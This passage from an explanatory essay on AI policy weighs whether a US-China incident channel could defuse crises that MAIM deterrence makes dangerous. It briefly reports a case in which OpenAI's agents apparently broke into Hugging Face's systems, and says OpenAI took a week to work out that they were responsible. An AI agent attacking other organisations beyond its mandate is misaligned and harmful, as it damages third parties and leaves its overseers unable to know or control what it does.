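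The agreement is closer to Mazarr's reassurance than to MAIM, since a channel for incidents does not limit anyone's AI or open a data centre to inspection. Trump also made clear that he was not offering to slow down when, within days, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

Even so, the channel could help with the kind of mistake that MAIM makes dangerous. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese developer instead of Hugging Face, Beijing would have traced the attack to an American company and might have assumed that Washington had ordered it. The channel would let American officials explain that the attack was an accident, but a government that had ordered it would say the same. The officials would need evidence, such as the agents' records or an independent investigation, and could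 provide it only if they knew what the company's systems had been doing. In the real case, it took OpenAI until 20 July to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public.
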